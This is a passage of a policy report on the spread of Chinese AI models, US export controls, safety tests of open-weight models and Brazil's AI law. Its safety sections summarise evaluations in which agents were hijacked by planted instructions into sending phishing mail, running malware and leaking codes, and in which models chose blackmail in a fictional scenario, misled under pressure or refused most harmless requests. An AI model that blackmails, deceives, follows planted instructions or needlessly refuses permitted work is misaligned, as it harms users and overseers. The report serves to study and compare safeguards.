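Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) reports that DeepSeek became the most downloaded app in 140 markets, including Brazil and India, within weeks of its release, and had more than 125 million downloads by July 2025. These are downloads of the phone app, which sends requests to DeepSeek's servers, not of the model's weights. Many users may have tried the app only once, which would fit the fall in web traffic after February.

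Developers seem to use Chinese models more than the public does. In August 2025, Chinese models had about 6 percent of website visits but handled about 16 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Wang and Siler-Evans note that the OpenRouter figure leaves out newer ChatGPT models, so the Chinese share of all developer use was probably lower. The OpenRouter figure is also worldwide and could mostly reflect programmers in rich countries.

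The 2026 evidence on developers shows the direction of change more than its size. Criddle reported in January that China had overtaken the United States in the global market for open models. *Microsoft considers DeepSeek as OpenAI costs mount* (Liang, 2026) reported in June that Microsoft was considering a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek V4 for Copilot Cowork, one of its business products. Microsoft had banned its employees from using DeepSeek the year before, according to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026).

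If Microsoft went ahead, an office worker in Jakarta could use a Chinese model every day under an American brand. A study of websites would count this as American use. The worker might get Microsoft's filters and monitoring on top of whatever safeguards DeepSeek had trained into the model, so who hosts a model may matter more for safety practice than who trained it.

Counts of weight downloads would help, but they are hard to interpret. A Brazilian cloud company can download a model once and serve it to a million people, while a student's test script might download the same model fifty times. People can also copy weights from one another without using the original site. Users who switch to open-weight models don't necessarily switch to Chinese ones. Simons mentions Meta's Llama, an American model family, and InkubaLM, a small South African model, as affordable options for Africans.

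### Price, language and phones

Wang and Siler-Evans considered three reasons people might choose Chinese models and concluded that none explained the pattern. They think DeepSeek became popular because it was finally good enough, and that switching is easy.

Price is the most obvious candidate. In July 2025, Chinese companies charged developers about a sixth to a quarter of what American companies did. Suppose a start-up in Nairobi sends a model a billion tokens a month and gets 200 million back. At the prices Wang and Siler-Evans list, the monthly bills would be:

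- DeepSeek R1: 1,000 × $0.55 + 200 × $2.19 = $988
- ChatGPT 4.1: 1,000 × $2.00 + 200 × $8.00 = $3,600

The real saving would be smaller, because R1 generates long chains of reasoning that users also pay for, but it would still matter to a small company.

About 98 percent of ChatGPT users pay nothing, so Wang and Siler-Evans doubt that price explains their website data. Microsoft disagrees and argues that DeepSeek's free chatbot removed the need for credit cards and paid upgrades. Microsoft's argument has some merit because free American services had limits. Claude, for example, allowed ten free queries every five hours. A student in Lagos who reached the limit and had no international credit card could switch to DeepSeek. Neither source has data on how many people did this.

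Wang and Siler-Evans counted how many languages each company claims its model supports. Alibaba claimed 119 for Qwen3, Google 111 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek 102 for R1, and nearly all the leading models supported Portuguese and Indonesian. Chinese companies have caught up in the number of languages they claim to support, but a model can "support" Indonesian and still write it badly. Microsoft uses a better measure, which is to ask models the same questions in 14 languages. These include Indonesian, Portuguese, Swahili and Yoruba, but not Hausa or Igbo, which tens of millions of Nigerians speak.

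South Korea's experience suggests that people use AI more when it works well in their language. OpenAI's free models went from scoring 16 on the Korean university entrance exam (GPT-3.5) to 75 (GPT-4o) and then 100 (GPT-5). AI use there rose from 25.9 percent of working-age people in the first half of 2025 to 37.1 percent in early 2026. New government policies and a craze for AI-generated cartoon images also contributed, so the effect of better Korean is uncertain. Any such effect favoured an American company, but a Chinese company might gain users in northern Nigeria in the same way if it were the first to produce a really good Hausa model.

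Phones may better explain DeepSeek's popularity in Africa. According to the Associated Press story, DeepSeek's popularity in many places coincided with its being the default chatbot on phones from Huawei and other Chinese companies. Microsoft adds that Chinese companies promoted DeepSeek through deals with African telecom operators. An earlier export control may also have helped DeepSeek somewhat, because Huawei's newer phones have lacked Google's apps since the United States restricted sales to the company in 2019.

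### The role of export controls

The US government announced the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, and DeepSeek released R1 a week later. Judging by the dates alone, either event could explain the rise of Chinese models.

The rule is a poor explanation for other reasons. Its caps on chip imports never came into force, and even if they had, they would not have stopped a Brazilian from using ChatGPT on OpenAI's servers. Chinese services also gained in all 135 countries, including the United States and the allies in the rule's top tier. The Trump administration's announcement in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule can hardly explain the decline in the Chinese share. Most of that decline had happened by then, with the share already down from 13 to about 8 percent that month.

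DeepSeek's largest shares outside China are in Belarus, Cuba and Russia, followed by Iran at about 25 percent and Syria at about 23 percent. Microsoft describes these as places where US services face restrictions or access to foreign technology is limited. This is the best evidence in the usage data that losing access to American models leads people to use Chinese ones, although these countries' politics would probably have favoured a Chinese supplier anyway. The restrictions also go well beyond chip controls and include sanctions, companies' own decisions and, in some cases, government censorship.

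People seem to switch from American to Chinese models only when they face a barrier to using the American ones and have a good alternative. According to Wang and Siler-Evans, the use of Chinese services outside China and Hong Kong was negligible before R1, even though American companies were not serving Russia or Cuba normally in 2024. Since R1, any country that loses access to American models has a good alternative, so a withdrawal like the one in June 2026 would probably push more people towards Chinese models now than it would have in 2024.

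Export controls may also have affected which models people use indirectly, by changing what Chinese companies build. *Why China's Affordable AI Is a Worry for Silicon Valley*, a Bloomberg explainer, describes how Chinese developers responded to the chip shortage by making more compressed models. Smaller and cheaper models suit users in Indonesia or Nigeria, so controls aimed at China could have made Chinese models more attractive there. But with more chips, Chinese companies might have built better models and served more foreign customers. Nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have released without the controls, which could have either increased or reduced the use of Chinese models overall.

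A chip restriction on a middle-income country could even reduce its use of large open-weight models. Kimi K3 needs dozens of advanced chips, so a Brazilian company that cannot get a licence for them cannot host the model. Its customers might then rent it from an American cloud company or go back to an American chatbot. The usual displacement argument applies better to small models that run on ordinary computers.

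### Data that would separate the causes

The November 2026 rule offers a better test than the AI Diffusion Rule, because it is in force and covers some countries but not their neighbours. Researchers could compare Thailand, which is on the list, with the Philippines, which is not. Suppose that Chinese models' share of cloud customers' requests rises from 10 to 16 percent in Thailand and from 10 to 14 percent in the Philippines over the following year. The estimated effect of the rule would be:

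(16 − 10) − (14 − 10) = 2 percentage points

Most of the increase in Thailand would then have happened without the rule. These figures are invented. The method works only if the two countries had similar trends before the rule. Researchers would need monthly records from cloud companies, because website visits would not reflect most of a chip rule's effect.

Comparing Poland and Germany could help show whether fear of the AI Diffusion Rule pushed buyers toward Chinese models before anyone enforced it. Both countries are in the EU, and Microsoft puts AI use in the first half of 2025 at 26.4 percent in Poland and 26.5 percent in Germany, but only Poland faced a cap on advanced AI chips. If Polish companies moved to Chinese models faster than German ones between January and May 2025, fear of the cap is a plausible reason.

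Each of the other explanations calls for its own comparison.

| Possible cause | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| Withdrawal of American models | Daily use of open-weight models from 12 June to 1 July 2026, among customers who lost the two Anthropic models and customers who had never used them |
| Price | Use in one country before and after a company changes its prices or its free limits |
| Language | Model choice among Hausa and Yoruba speakers, alongside tests of each model in both languages |
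| Pre-installed apps | DeepSeek use among owners of Huawei phones and of similarly priced phones from other makers in the same city |
| Political alignment | Use before and after a change of government, with prices and phones unchanged |

Cloud companies, app stores and phone makers already hold much of this information. The test of the June withdrawal is the most urgent because the Anthropic models returned on 1 July and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 soon after, on 17 July. Any lasting change in behaviour after that could be due to either the withdrawal or Kimi K3.

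### China's offers to developing countries

China presents access to AI as something it gives to poorer countries. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping promised to support open-source models and to provide AI as an "international public good". Lim and Wen (2026) report in *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* that China also launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. Many analysts see it as a rival to Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. Xi warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices", and export controls make that message more persuasive.

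Wang and Siler-Evans searched embassy websites and found 401 Chinese announcements of AI cooperation between 2015 and May 2025, against 304 American ones. The announcements covered investment, joint research, academic exchanges, student programmes and conferences. By 2024, Chinese embassies had announced cooperation with 113 countries and American embassies with 91. A one-day workshop counts as much as a national agreement, so the totals are a better measure of diplomatic effort than of help provided. Wang and Siler-Evans doubt that embassies affect which chatbot ordinary people use, but think they may influence what governments and large companies choose.

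Wang and Siler-Evans left out announcements that discussed AI risks or security, so their count cannot show what China asks about safety. China's general statements do mention safety. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 calls for AI risk assessment and testing, as well as open models and help for developing countries. But the plan is a statement of aims, and companies can use a Chinese model without their country first setting up a testing body.

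The model's licence is a better guide to what users must do. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the model as long as they keep the copyright notice. A hospital in Recife that downloads R1 doesn't have to test it for safety, report incidents to DeepSeek or promise to leave the safeguards in place. American chip licences have not required model tests or reports of harm by AI either, so neither country's offer does much for safety practice on these points, though the American offer includes more requirements on chip security.

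Governments can still attach their own conditions. Nigeria could ask Huawei to fund a testing laboratory as part of a data-centre deal, or require telecom companies that bundle DeepSeek to report serious incidents. Competition between suppliers should help Nigeria set such conditions. In *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*, an analysis for CSIS, Dhanani (2026) points out that India and the Gulf states are also expanding what they offer countries in the Global South.

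American researchers have started to treat the spread of Chinese models as a reason to change US policy. In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) recommend more support for American open models, incentives for permissive licences and a "recalibration" of export controls. These measures might win back users in Brazil or Indonesia, but they would do less for safeguards, because anyone who downloads an American open-weight model can alter it as freely as a Chinese one.

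## Safety tests of open-weight models, in English and other languages

Displacement makes people less safe only if the models they move to have weaker safeguards than the ones they leave. Controlled tests can check this by giving different models the same requests. In September 2025, DeepSeek's models had far weaker safeguards than American ones. By mid-2026, at least one Chinese open-weight model resisted standard attacks fairly well, but it still helped with hacking tasks and answered more of the sensitive biology questions than American models did. There is much less evidence for languages other than English.

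### The 2025 test of DeepSeek

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published that September, reports two large gaps in safety.

One test concerned jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that a model's safeguards fail. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the US reference models.

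The other test concerned agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. An agent is "hijacked" when it follows instructions that an outsider has planted in material it reads. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow planted instructions than those running on US frontier models. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the original R1 tried to send out two-factor security codes in 37 percent of tests, compared with 4 percent for US models.

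Hijacking is probably the more worrying result for ordinary users. A jailbreak requires a user who wants to do harm, but a clinic in Recife that lets an agent sort its email could have its passwords stolen even if its staff do nothing wrong.

American models are also vulnerable. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents. They succeeded at least once against all 13 frontier models, though some models failed far more often than others. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the weaker ones too, but attacks that worked on the weaker models rarely worked on the more resistant ones. The clinic could therefore be harmed by an attack developed against a different model.

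CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip export rules and issued the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models. The department has an interest in presenting Chinese AI as unsafe. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the DeepSeek results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

In 2025, CAISI reported that a US model cost 35 percent less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. But in its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) found the Chinese model cheaper than the closest US equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. Because CAISI has also published results less favorable to the department, its measurements are easier to trust than the Commerce Secretary's interpretation of them. The V4 Pro evaluation did not cover safeguards, so CAISI's 94 percent figure describes only DeepSeek's 2025 models.

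### Openness, developer or date

The DeepSeek models were open-weight, unlike most of the American ones, and came from a different developer. R1 was also more than six months older than GPT-5. Any of these differences could have caused the gap.

The American gpt-oss helps to separate them, because it is open-weight too. NIST reports only an average for the US models in the jailbreak test. If all four took part, the highest rate gpt-oss could have had is:

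4 × 8% = 32%

The 32 percent figure assumes that the other three answered nothing, and it is still only about a third of R1-0528's rate. Ticong reports a range of 5 to 12 percent for the US models, which suggests that gpt-oss's rate was well below 32 percent if CAISI included it.

Other tests also suggest that openness is not the main cause of weak safety performance. In *aiXamine* (2026), a comparison of many models, the larger gpt-oss model, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Google's Gemma 4, all open-weight, matched or beat closed models at refusing harmful requests. Grok 4.1, a closed American model, did worse than the other closed models.

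Chinese open-weight models also differ a lot in safety. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested four of them on thousands of Chinese-language prompts. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave unsafe answers 24 percent of the time and Kimi K2.5 28 percent, while Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and MiniMax's M2.5 gave substantially fewer. Kimi K2.5 gave unsafe answers more often than DeepSeek-V3.2 even though it refused 32 percent of requests and DeepSeek-V3.2 only 12 percent, so refusal rates alone would mislead a regulator comparing the two.

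Knowing the developer is not enough either. The figures below, from *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), show how often jailbreaks succeeded.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Jailbreaks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | Open | 4% |
| Qwen3-max | Alibaba | Closed | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | Closed | Over 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | Open | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | DeepSeek | Open | 45% |

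Meta's newer model failed about seven times as often as its older one, and a closed Google model did roughly as badly. DeepSeek's model was the worst of the five, giving harmful answers 12 percent of the time even without a jailbreak. DeepSeek therefore seems to have had a weakness that did not depend on CAISI's choice of tests. But a ministry in Jakarta could not have predicted these results from a model's country of origin, age or licence. It would have had to look up or run a test of the exact model it planned to use.

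Openness matters more after release, because a developer can't repair the safeguards in copies that other people run.

### Assessments in 2026

In July 2026 CAISI tested the safeguards of GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai had released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. Its findings are much more mixed than those of the DeepSeek evaluation.

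GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 clearly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it. CAISI then used an automated system that kept developing new attacks, and GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these attacks for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones.

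The safeguards worked less well when nothing in the request sounded malicious. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack, and the model refused none of them. It also answered sensitive biology questions far more often than US models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test.

CAISI ran the American models with their developers' extra filters on. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers without any added filters, as a hospital in Surabaya would if it downloaded one and did nothing else. The results fairly compare what the hospital would get from each option. Because the filters may account for much of the remaining gap, the results are a poor guide to how well each developer trained its model. Z.ai's own online service might also have blocked more requests.

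The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, also from July, covered only hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The network had no active defenders, so a real company might be harder to attack.

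Kimi K3 attempted all of these tasks despite its safeguards. The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so the assessment cannot show how much better American safeguards would have done on the same tasks.

Weak safeguards become more dangerous as models improve. Britain's AI Security Institute estimates that leading open-weight models now trail closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also reports that safeguards barely hindered the institute's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. One long attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The DeepSeek model got less far than the other two, but an attacker can afford to run it many times.

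Strict safeguards can also hinder defenders. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code. It used a Chinese open-weight model instead, Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. A bank's security team in Lagos could run into the same problem, and might reasonably keep an open-weight model for such investigations.

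### The same model with two hosts

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Kimi K3 in two setups. One used Moonshot's service, with its filter active and the model's step-by-step reasoning on. The other used the official weights on another company's servers, with no filter and the reasoning off.

| Test | Moonshot's service | Another host |
|---|---|---|
| Chose blackmail in a fictional scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
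| Honesty score under pressure to mislead (1 is best) | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Refused unsafe requests | 98% | 87% |
| Refused harmless requests | 70% | 4% |

Moonshot's service looks safer on the first three rows, but a service that rejects 70 percent of harmless requests would be nearly useless to a school or clinic. The refusal figures are also uncertain because the audit's appendix gives different ones. The two setups differed in both the filter and the reasoning, so Agarwal can't tell which caused the difference in results.

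Even so, the audit suggests that how a cloud company in São Paulo sets up Kimi K3 can greatly affect the model's safety. Brazil could regulate that company directly but has little power over Moonshot.

Agarwal's other comparisons show that ranking models on one test can mislead. On a public set of jailbreak prompts, where 0 is the best score, the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 scored 0.03 and 0.05, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.20. Moonshot's filter may have helped Kimi K3. In the blackmail scenario, DeepSeek V4 Pro misbehaved in 98 percent of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. A user who worries mainly about jailbreaks could sensibly choose a different model from one who wants to give an agent access to company email.

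### Ten languages, including Kiswahili and Malay

Most of these tests were in English or Chinese. The best evidence on other languages comes from a joint exercise that Singapore led with testing bodies from the European Union and seven other countries, including Kenya. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, January 2026) reports tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large from France and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

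The full test had 699 prompts in each language, and the project needed more than 6,000 new translations. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Some were harmless, to test whether the models could tell them from harmful ones. Another AI model graded the answers, then human reviewers who knew the language checked them, and the human verdict was final. The main measure was the share of acceptable answers, meaning those that were relevant and unlikely to enable harm.

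Results in other languages stayed within about 10 to 15 percent of the English results. Across languages, one model averaged 85 percent acceptable and the other 74 percent. Vij and colleagues do not say which model had which average.

A gap of that size can double a model's failure rate. If acceptable answers fall from 90 percent in English to 80 percent in another language, failures rise from 10 to 20 percent. The two models' averages also differed by 11 points, so a ministry might gain as much safety by choosing the better model as it would lose by working in its own language.

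The models did worst on jailbreak prompts. In Kiswahili, Japanese and Korean, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of them. The models also differed unusually widely in Kiswahili, by up to 31 percentage points in one category. Some Kiswahili answers were invented or made no sense. Others began with a warning but then gave part of the harmful instructions.

Malay answers showed the same pattern of a warning followed by harmful details. The models also mixed Malay with similar languages. The exercise did not include Indonesian, Portuguese, Hausa, Yoruba or Igbo. Indonesian is very close to Malay, so the Malay findings are the nearest thing to evidence for Indonesia. For Nigeria, the exercise covers only people who use AI in English.

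English was not always the safest language. Its privacy results were about 8 percent below those of the best other language for one model and 14 percent below for the other. Political content can also vary by language. In December 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. English tests are therefore a fairly poor guide to whether a model will behave better or worse in another language.

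Vij and colleagues based their results on only one run per language, and most languages had few reviewers. Both models are old, and Google has since released Gemma 4. Neither model is Chinese, which is a serious gap for the displacement argument because the results don't show whether a Kenyan who switches to DeepSeek gets weaker safeguards in Kiswahili.

Translation caused problems too. One prompt used copying T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* as an example of a copyright violation, but the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the Canadian reviewers saw no reason for a model to refuse. Brazilian testers would need prompts that fit Brazilian law, and probably Brazilian scams and slang.

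The exercise is also useful to countries that want to run their own tests. The AI grader disagreed with human reviewers on more than 5 percent of answers in six languages, and on 19 percent in Japanese. Kiswahili and Malay were not among the six, but the grader's most common mistake was to accept an answer because it opened with a warning. Models failed in those two languages by giving such answers. A small testing body in Nairobi could probably use a model for the first round of grading, as long as Kiswahili speakers checked a good sample of the answers it accepted.

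### Adapting a model to a local language

A ministry that finds that an open-weight model works poorly in Hausa will probably fine-tune it on Hausa texts. Fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards, even if the new texts are harmless, because it changes the same parameters that the model relies on to refuse harmful requests. The model may therefore refuse fewer of these requests even as its Hausa improves.

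People can also remove safeguards deliberately. CAISI left the refusal training intact in the models it tested and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse them. GLM-5.2's good results on malicious hacking requests may therefore not apply to a copy with its safeguards removed.

Fine-tuning can also make a model safer. Ticong reports that Huawei and Zhejiang University made DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of R1 that Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats. A ministry could try something similar by adding examples of good refusals in Hausa to its training texts.

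The ministry should at least run the same safety test before and after fine-tuning, in the language people will use. In a hypothetical example, the original model refuses 450 of 500 harmful requests in Hausa, and the fine-tuned model refuses 380. The refusal rate falls from 90 to 76 percent, and the number of harmful requests it does not refuse rises from 50 to 120. A test in English might miss this change completely.

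If the safeguards have weakened, the ministry can retrain the model or add a filter that checks requests and answers. Because the ministry controls the servers, it can also keep logs and block people who misuse the service. A filter that works well in English may miss harmful requests in Hausa, so it needs testing in Hausa too. This work takes staff who know both the language and the technology, and a ministry that chose an open-weight model to save money may not have budgeted for them.

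### From test results to harm

These tests measured how often models failed on requests that the testers chose. None measured harm in actual use in Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria or any other middle-income country. That harm also depends on how many people make such requests and what they could do with the answers.

Take two invented services. One runs a closed model that answers 8 percent of malicious requests and receives 10,000 of them a month. The other runs an open-weight model that answers 94 percent but receives only 200:

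10,000 × 8% = 800 harmful answers

200 × 94% = 188 harmful answers

The safer model produces more harmful answers in total because far more people use it. But if all the malicious users moved to the open-weight service, it would receive 10,200 malicious requests a month and give 9,588 harmful answers. Displacement could therefore do a lot of harm even if few people switched, as long as they included the most dangerous users. These users have the strongest reason to switch, and they cannot be identified from the usage data.

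Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including what an agent has permission to do. A hijacked agent can't empty a hospital's bank account if it has no access to it. A hospital in Surabaya that uses a weak model with tight permissions could be safer than one that runs a strong model without restrictions.

To measure actual harm, researchers would need incident records that name the model, the host and the language, along with estimates of how much people used each model. Hosting companies and police forces may already have some of this information. Without it, a government can use the tests to identify which models deserve caution, but not to work out how many people have been hurt by a switch from one model to another.

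## Export controls and AI safety law in Brazil

In October 2026, Brazil still had no general law requiring companies to test AI models for safety. A bill that would require some testing, PL 2338/2023, had passed the Senate in December 2024, but the lower house had not voted on it. Brazilian companies could buy American AI chips without a licence throughout that time, so changes in chip access can't explain why the bill passed the Senate or then stalled. The US licence requirement of November 2026 mainly concerns Brazil's data centres and a planned federal supercomputer.

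### The national AI plan

Brazil launched its national AI plan, the PBIA, in 2024. MCTI, the science ministry, lists R$3.0 billion for AI infrastructure, R$1.4 billion for data and software, R$873 million for research and R$500 million for sustainability and renewable energy.

The plan also covers regulation and governance, but with far less money. A project list on the federal government's website, gov.br, includes R$40 million for a National Centre for Algorithmic Transparency and Trustworthy AI, R$12 million for an AI observatory and R$500,000 for guides to responsible AI. The infrastructure programme's budget is 57 times the total for these three projects.

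The centre is the closest thing on that list to a public body that could test models. Its R$40 million (about $8 million) is well below what Woodward and Rogoyski think a country would need each year for independent testing. A small centre could still be useful, because checking whether a model refuses harmful requests in Portuguese is fairly cheap. It is unclear whether the centre has opened.

### Tax breaks for data centres

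Redata is a special tax regime meant to attract data centres. It brings forward to 2026 some benefits of Brazil's wider tax reform, according to the communications ministry (Ministério das Comunicações, 2025). In an open letter on Redata, the technology industry association Brasscom (2026) put the cost of a 5-megawatt data centre at R$266 million in Brazil, R$197 million in Chile and R$126 million in Argentina. It put the tax burden at about 23 percent in Brazil and 8 percent in Chile. Brasscom's members would gain from lower taxes, which may have influenced its choice of comparison.

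The government created Redata by provisional measure, which takes effect immediately but lapses unless Congress turns it into law. *Política Nacional de Datacenters*, a set of slides, shows that the measure had been extended to February 2026 while officials were still working on the detailed regulations and the list of eligible products. In June 2026, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy drafting the lower house's version of the AI bill, asked Congress to prioritise a bill on data-centre incentives but ruled out putting the incentives in the AI bill (Sobreira, 2026, *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*).

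A combined law could have limited tax relief to data centres that accepted safety duties, such as reporting serious misuse. Brazil could still do this in a separate incentive law. This would be a form of conditional access that Brazil controls, although strict conditions might send some investors to Chile.

### One American supercomputer and one Chinese

Brazil's government originally planned to buy one large AI supercomputer. In August 2026 the science minister, Luciana Santos, said the government had rewritten its AI plan to buy two instead, one American and one Chinese, according to The Brazilian Report's *Brazil to order two supercomputers, one from each superpower*. Jornal de Brasília's *Lula muda planos e deve gastar R$ 2 bi em dois supercomputadores* (2026) put the cost at R$2 billion.

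President Lula's government announced a slightly larger package a week later. China Economic Review's *Brazil splits new supercomputer project between US, China* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, reports R$1.3 billion for a project in Rio de Janeiro with the Chinese companies Huawei and iFlytek, and about R$1 billion for a machine to be chosen by public tender. Officials expected Nvidia to win the tender. Jornal de Brasília's *Governo anuncia R$ 2,5 bi para IA, com supercomputador no RN* (2026) puts the total at R$2.5 billion and says some of the money is for developing chips.

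Buying from both the United States and China is a hedge against losing access to either. The announcement came about two months after the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, but The Brazilian Report describes the motive more generally, as a wish to avoid choosing between the two countries. The hedge also carries a legal risk, because the Rio project could conflict with the May 2025 US guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips if it uses them.

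The machine in the tender would go to a science park in Macaíba, near Natal in the northeast, according to Vilela (2026), in *RN vai abrigar supercomputador brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*. Queiroz (2026), in *Compra de supercomputador é adiada e pode avançar durante transição de governo*, gives the tender's value as R$959 million, or about $185 million. If all of this went on H100s at $25,000 each, it would buy:

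185,000,000 ÷ 25,000 = 7,400 H100s

The real number would be lower, because the price also covers storage, networking and other equipment. The government expects the machine to be among the ten most powerful in the world for AI, presumably in a ranking that excludes the much larger clusters of American AI companies. But 7,400 H100s, running at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, could reach 10^25 operations in about 40 days. The Brazilian state could then train a model presumed to pose systemic risk under the EU's AI Act, and would need a way to test it.

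The purchase was already late when the United States published its new rule on 16 November. The organisers had first moved the opening of bids from 8 October to 4 November, after the presidential election. On 29 October they suspended the tender to revise the technical specifications. Bidders must get another 35 working days once the organisers republish the tender, which probably pushes the choice of supplier into 2027 (Queiroz, 2026, *Supercomputador de R$ 1 bilhão da IA brasileira pode ficar para 2027*). The US rule could delay the purchase further.

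### Why Brazil is on the US list

In a statement quoted in C-Level Folha's *EUA incluem Brasil em lista de países com restrições para comprar chips* (2026), the US Commerce Department gave diversion risk, including through remote use of data centres in third countries, as its reason for listing Brazil. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, points out that the rule names no Brazilian company and gives no evidence of diversion in Brazil, and concludes that the listing is preventive.

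The Brazilian Report points to the data centre project at Pecém, in the state of Ceará. In *Data center no Brasil*, an opinion column for InfoMoney, Souza makes a similar argument about the Ceará data centre of ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. Souza argues that the US rule is aimed at the computing power Brazil wants to sell abroad.

This plausibly explains why US officials were worried about Brazil, but it doesn't fully explain the rule they chose. Existing rules covered chips for ByteDance's foreign subsidiaries, and the new remote-access limit covers large amounts of computing power it might rent from others. Listing the whole country mainly adds a licence requirement for buyers who are neither Chinese nor American, such as Brazilian universities. The Bureau of Industry and Security may want that because a Chinese customer could use a Brazilian company as a front, but it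 has not said so. The remote-access limit would also exempt some of ByteDance's work, because it does not count the systems that recommend videos on TikTok.

Igor Lucena, an economist interviewed in *Batalha da IA coloca Brasil na mira de Trump* (Galão, 2026), sees the listing as a sign of US displeasure with Brazil's regulation of large technology companies and its criticism of the Trump administration. If he is right, US chip controls could weaken technology regulation in Brazil. The timing is consistent with his view, since the lower house was about to vote on a bill giving Brazil's competition authority more power over large digital platforms. On 17 November, the day after the US announcement, the president of the lower house said the vote would probably move to the following week. *Votação do PL das big techs deverá ficar para a próxima semana* (Vilanova, 2026) reports that deputies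 were still negotiating the text.

But this is weak evidence for Lucena's theory. The rule treats Brazil the same way as four Asian countries, and pressure over Chinese access to chips had been building in Washington for other reasons. The theory would be more convincing if US officials raised the competition bill when Brazil asked for licences.

### Reactions in Brazil

The Brazilian government's first response was to assess the effects of the US restriction on chip imports, as Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026) reported on 17 November.

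The software industry association ABES warned that the rule could raise costs, discourage investment in data centres and put Brazilian companies at a disadvantage to American ones. Lucas (2026) reports in *Brasil é único país da América Latina incluído em lista dos EUA* that ABES wants the government and industry to approach the US authorities together. Lucas adds that universities and research centres may face extra procedures. Queiroz notes that the licence requirement covers both public and private buyers, so the federal supercomputer may need US approval even after the government has chosen a supplier.

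Lucena told Galão that the restriction could be one of the harshest sanctions the United States has ever imposed on Brazil. That seems exaggerated, since the restriction is a licence requirement and nobody knows yet how often licences will be refused. Brazilian companies can also still rent chips from American providers. Aragon (2026), in *Brasil na mira da guerra dos chips*, blames Brazil for failing to protect itself when it knew it depended on foreign chips.

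These reactions are about cost, competition and sovereignty rather than AI safety. Brazil could use the rule's comment period to ask for an exemption for hardware that public bodies need to test models. Granting it would be a small concession for the United States, since a testing laboratory needs dozens of chips rather than thousands.

### What the AI bill would require

PL 2338/2023 started as a draft by a commission of legal experts that the Senate set up in 2022. Its official title refers to the ethical and responsible use of AI "based on the centrality of the human person" (Abinee, *Informativo Semanal*, 2025, in translation).

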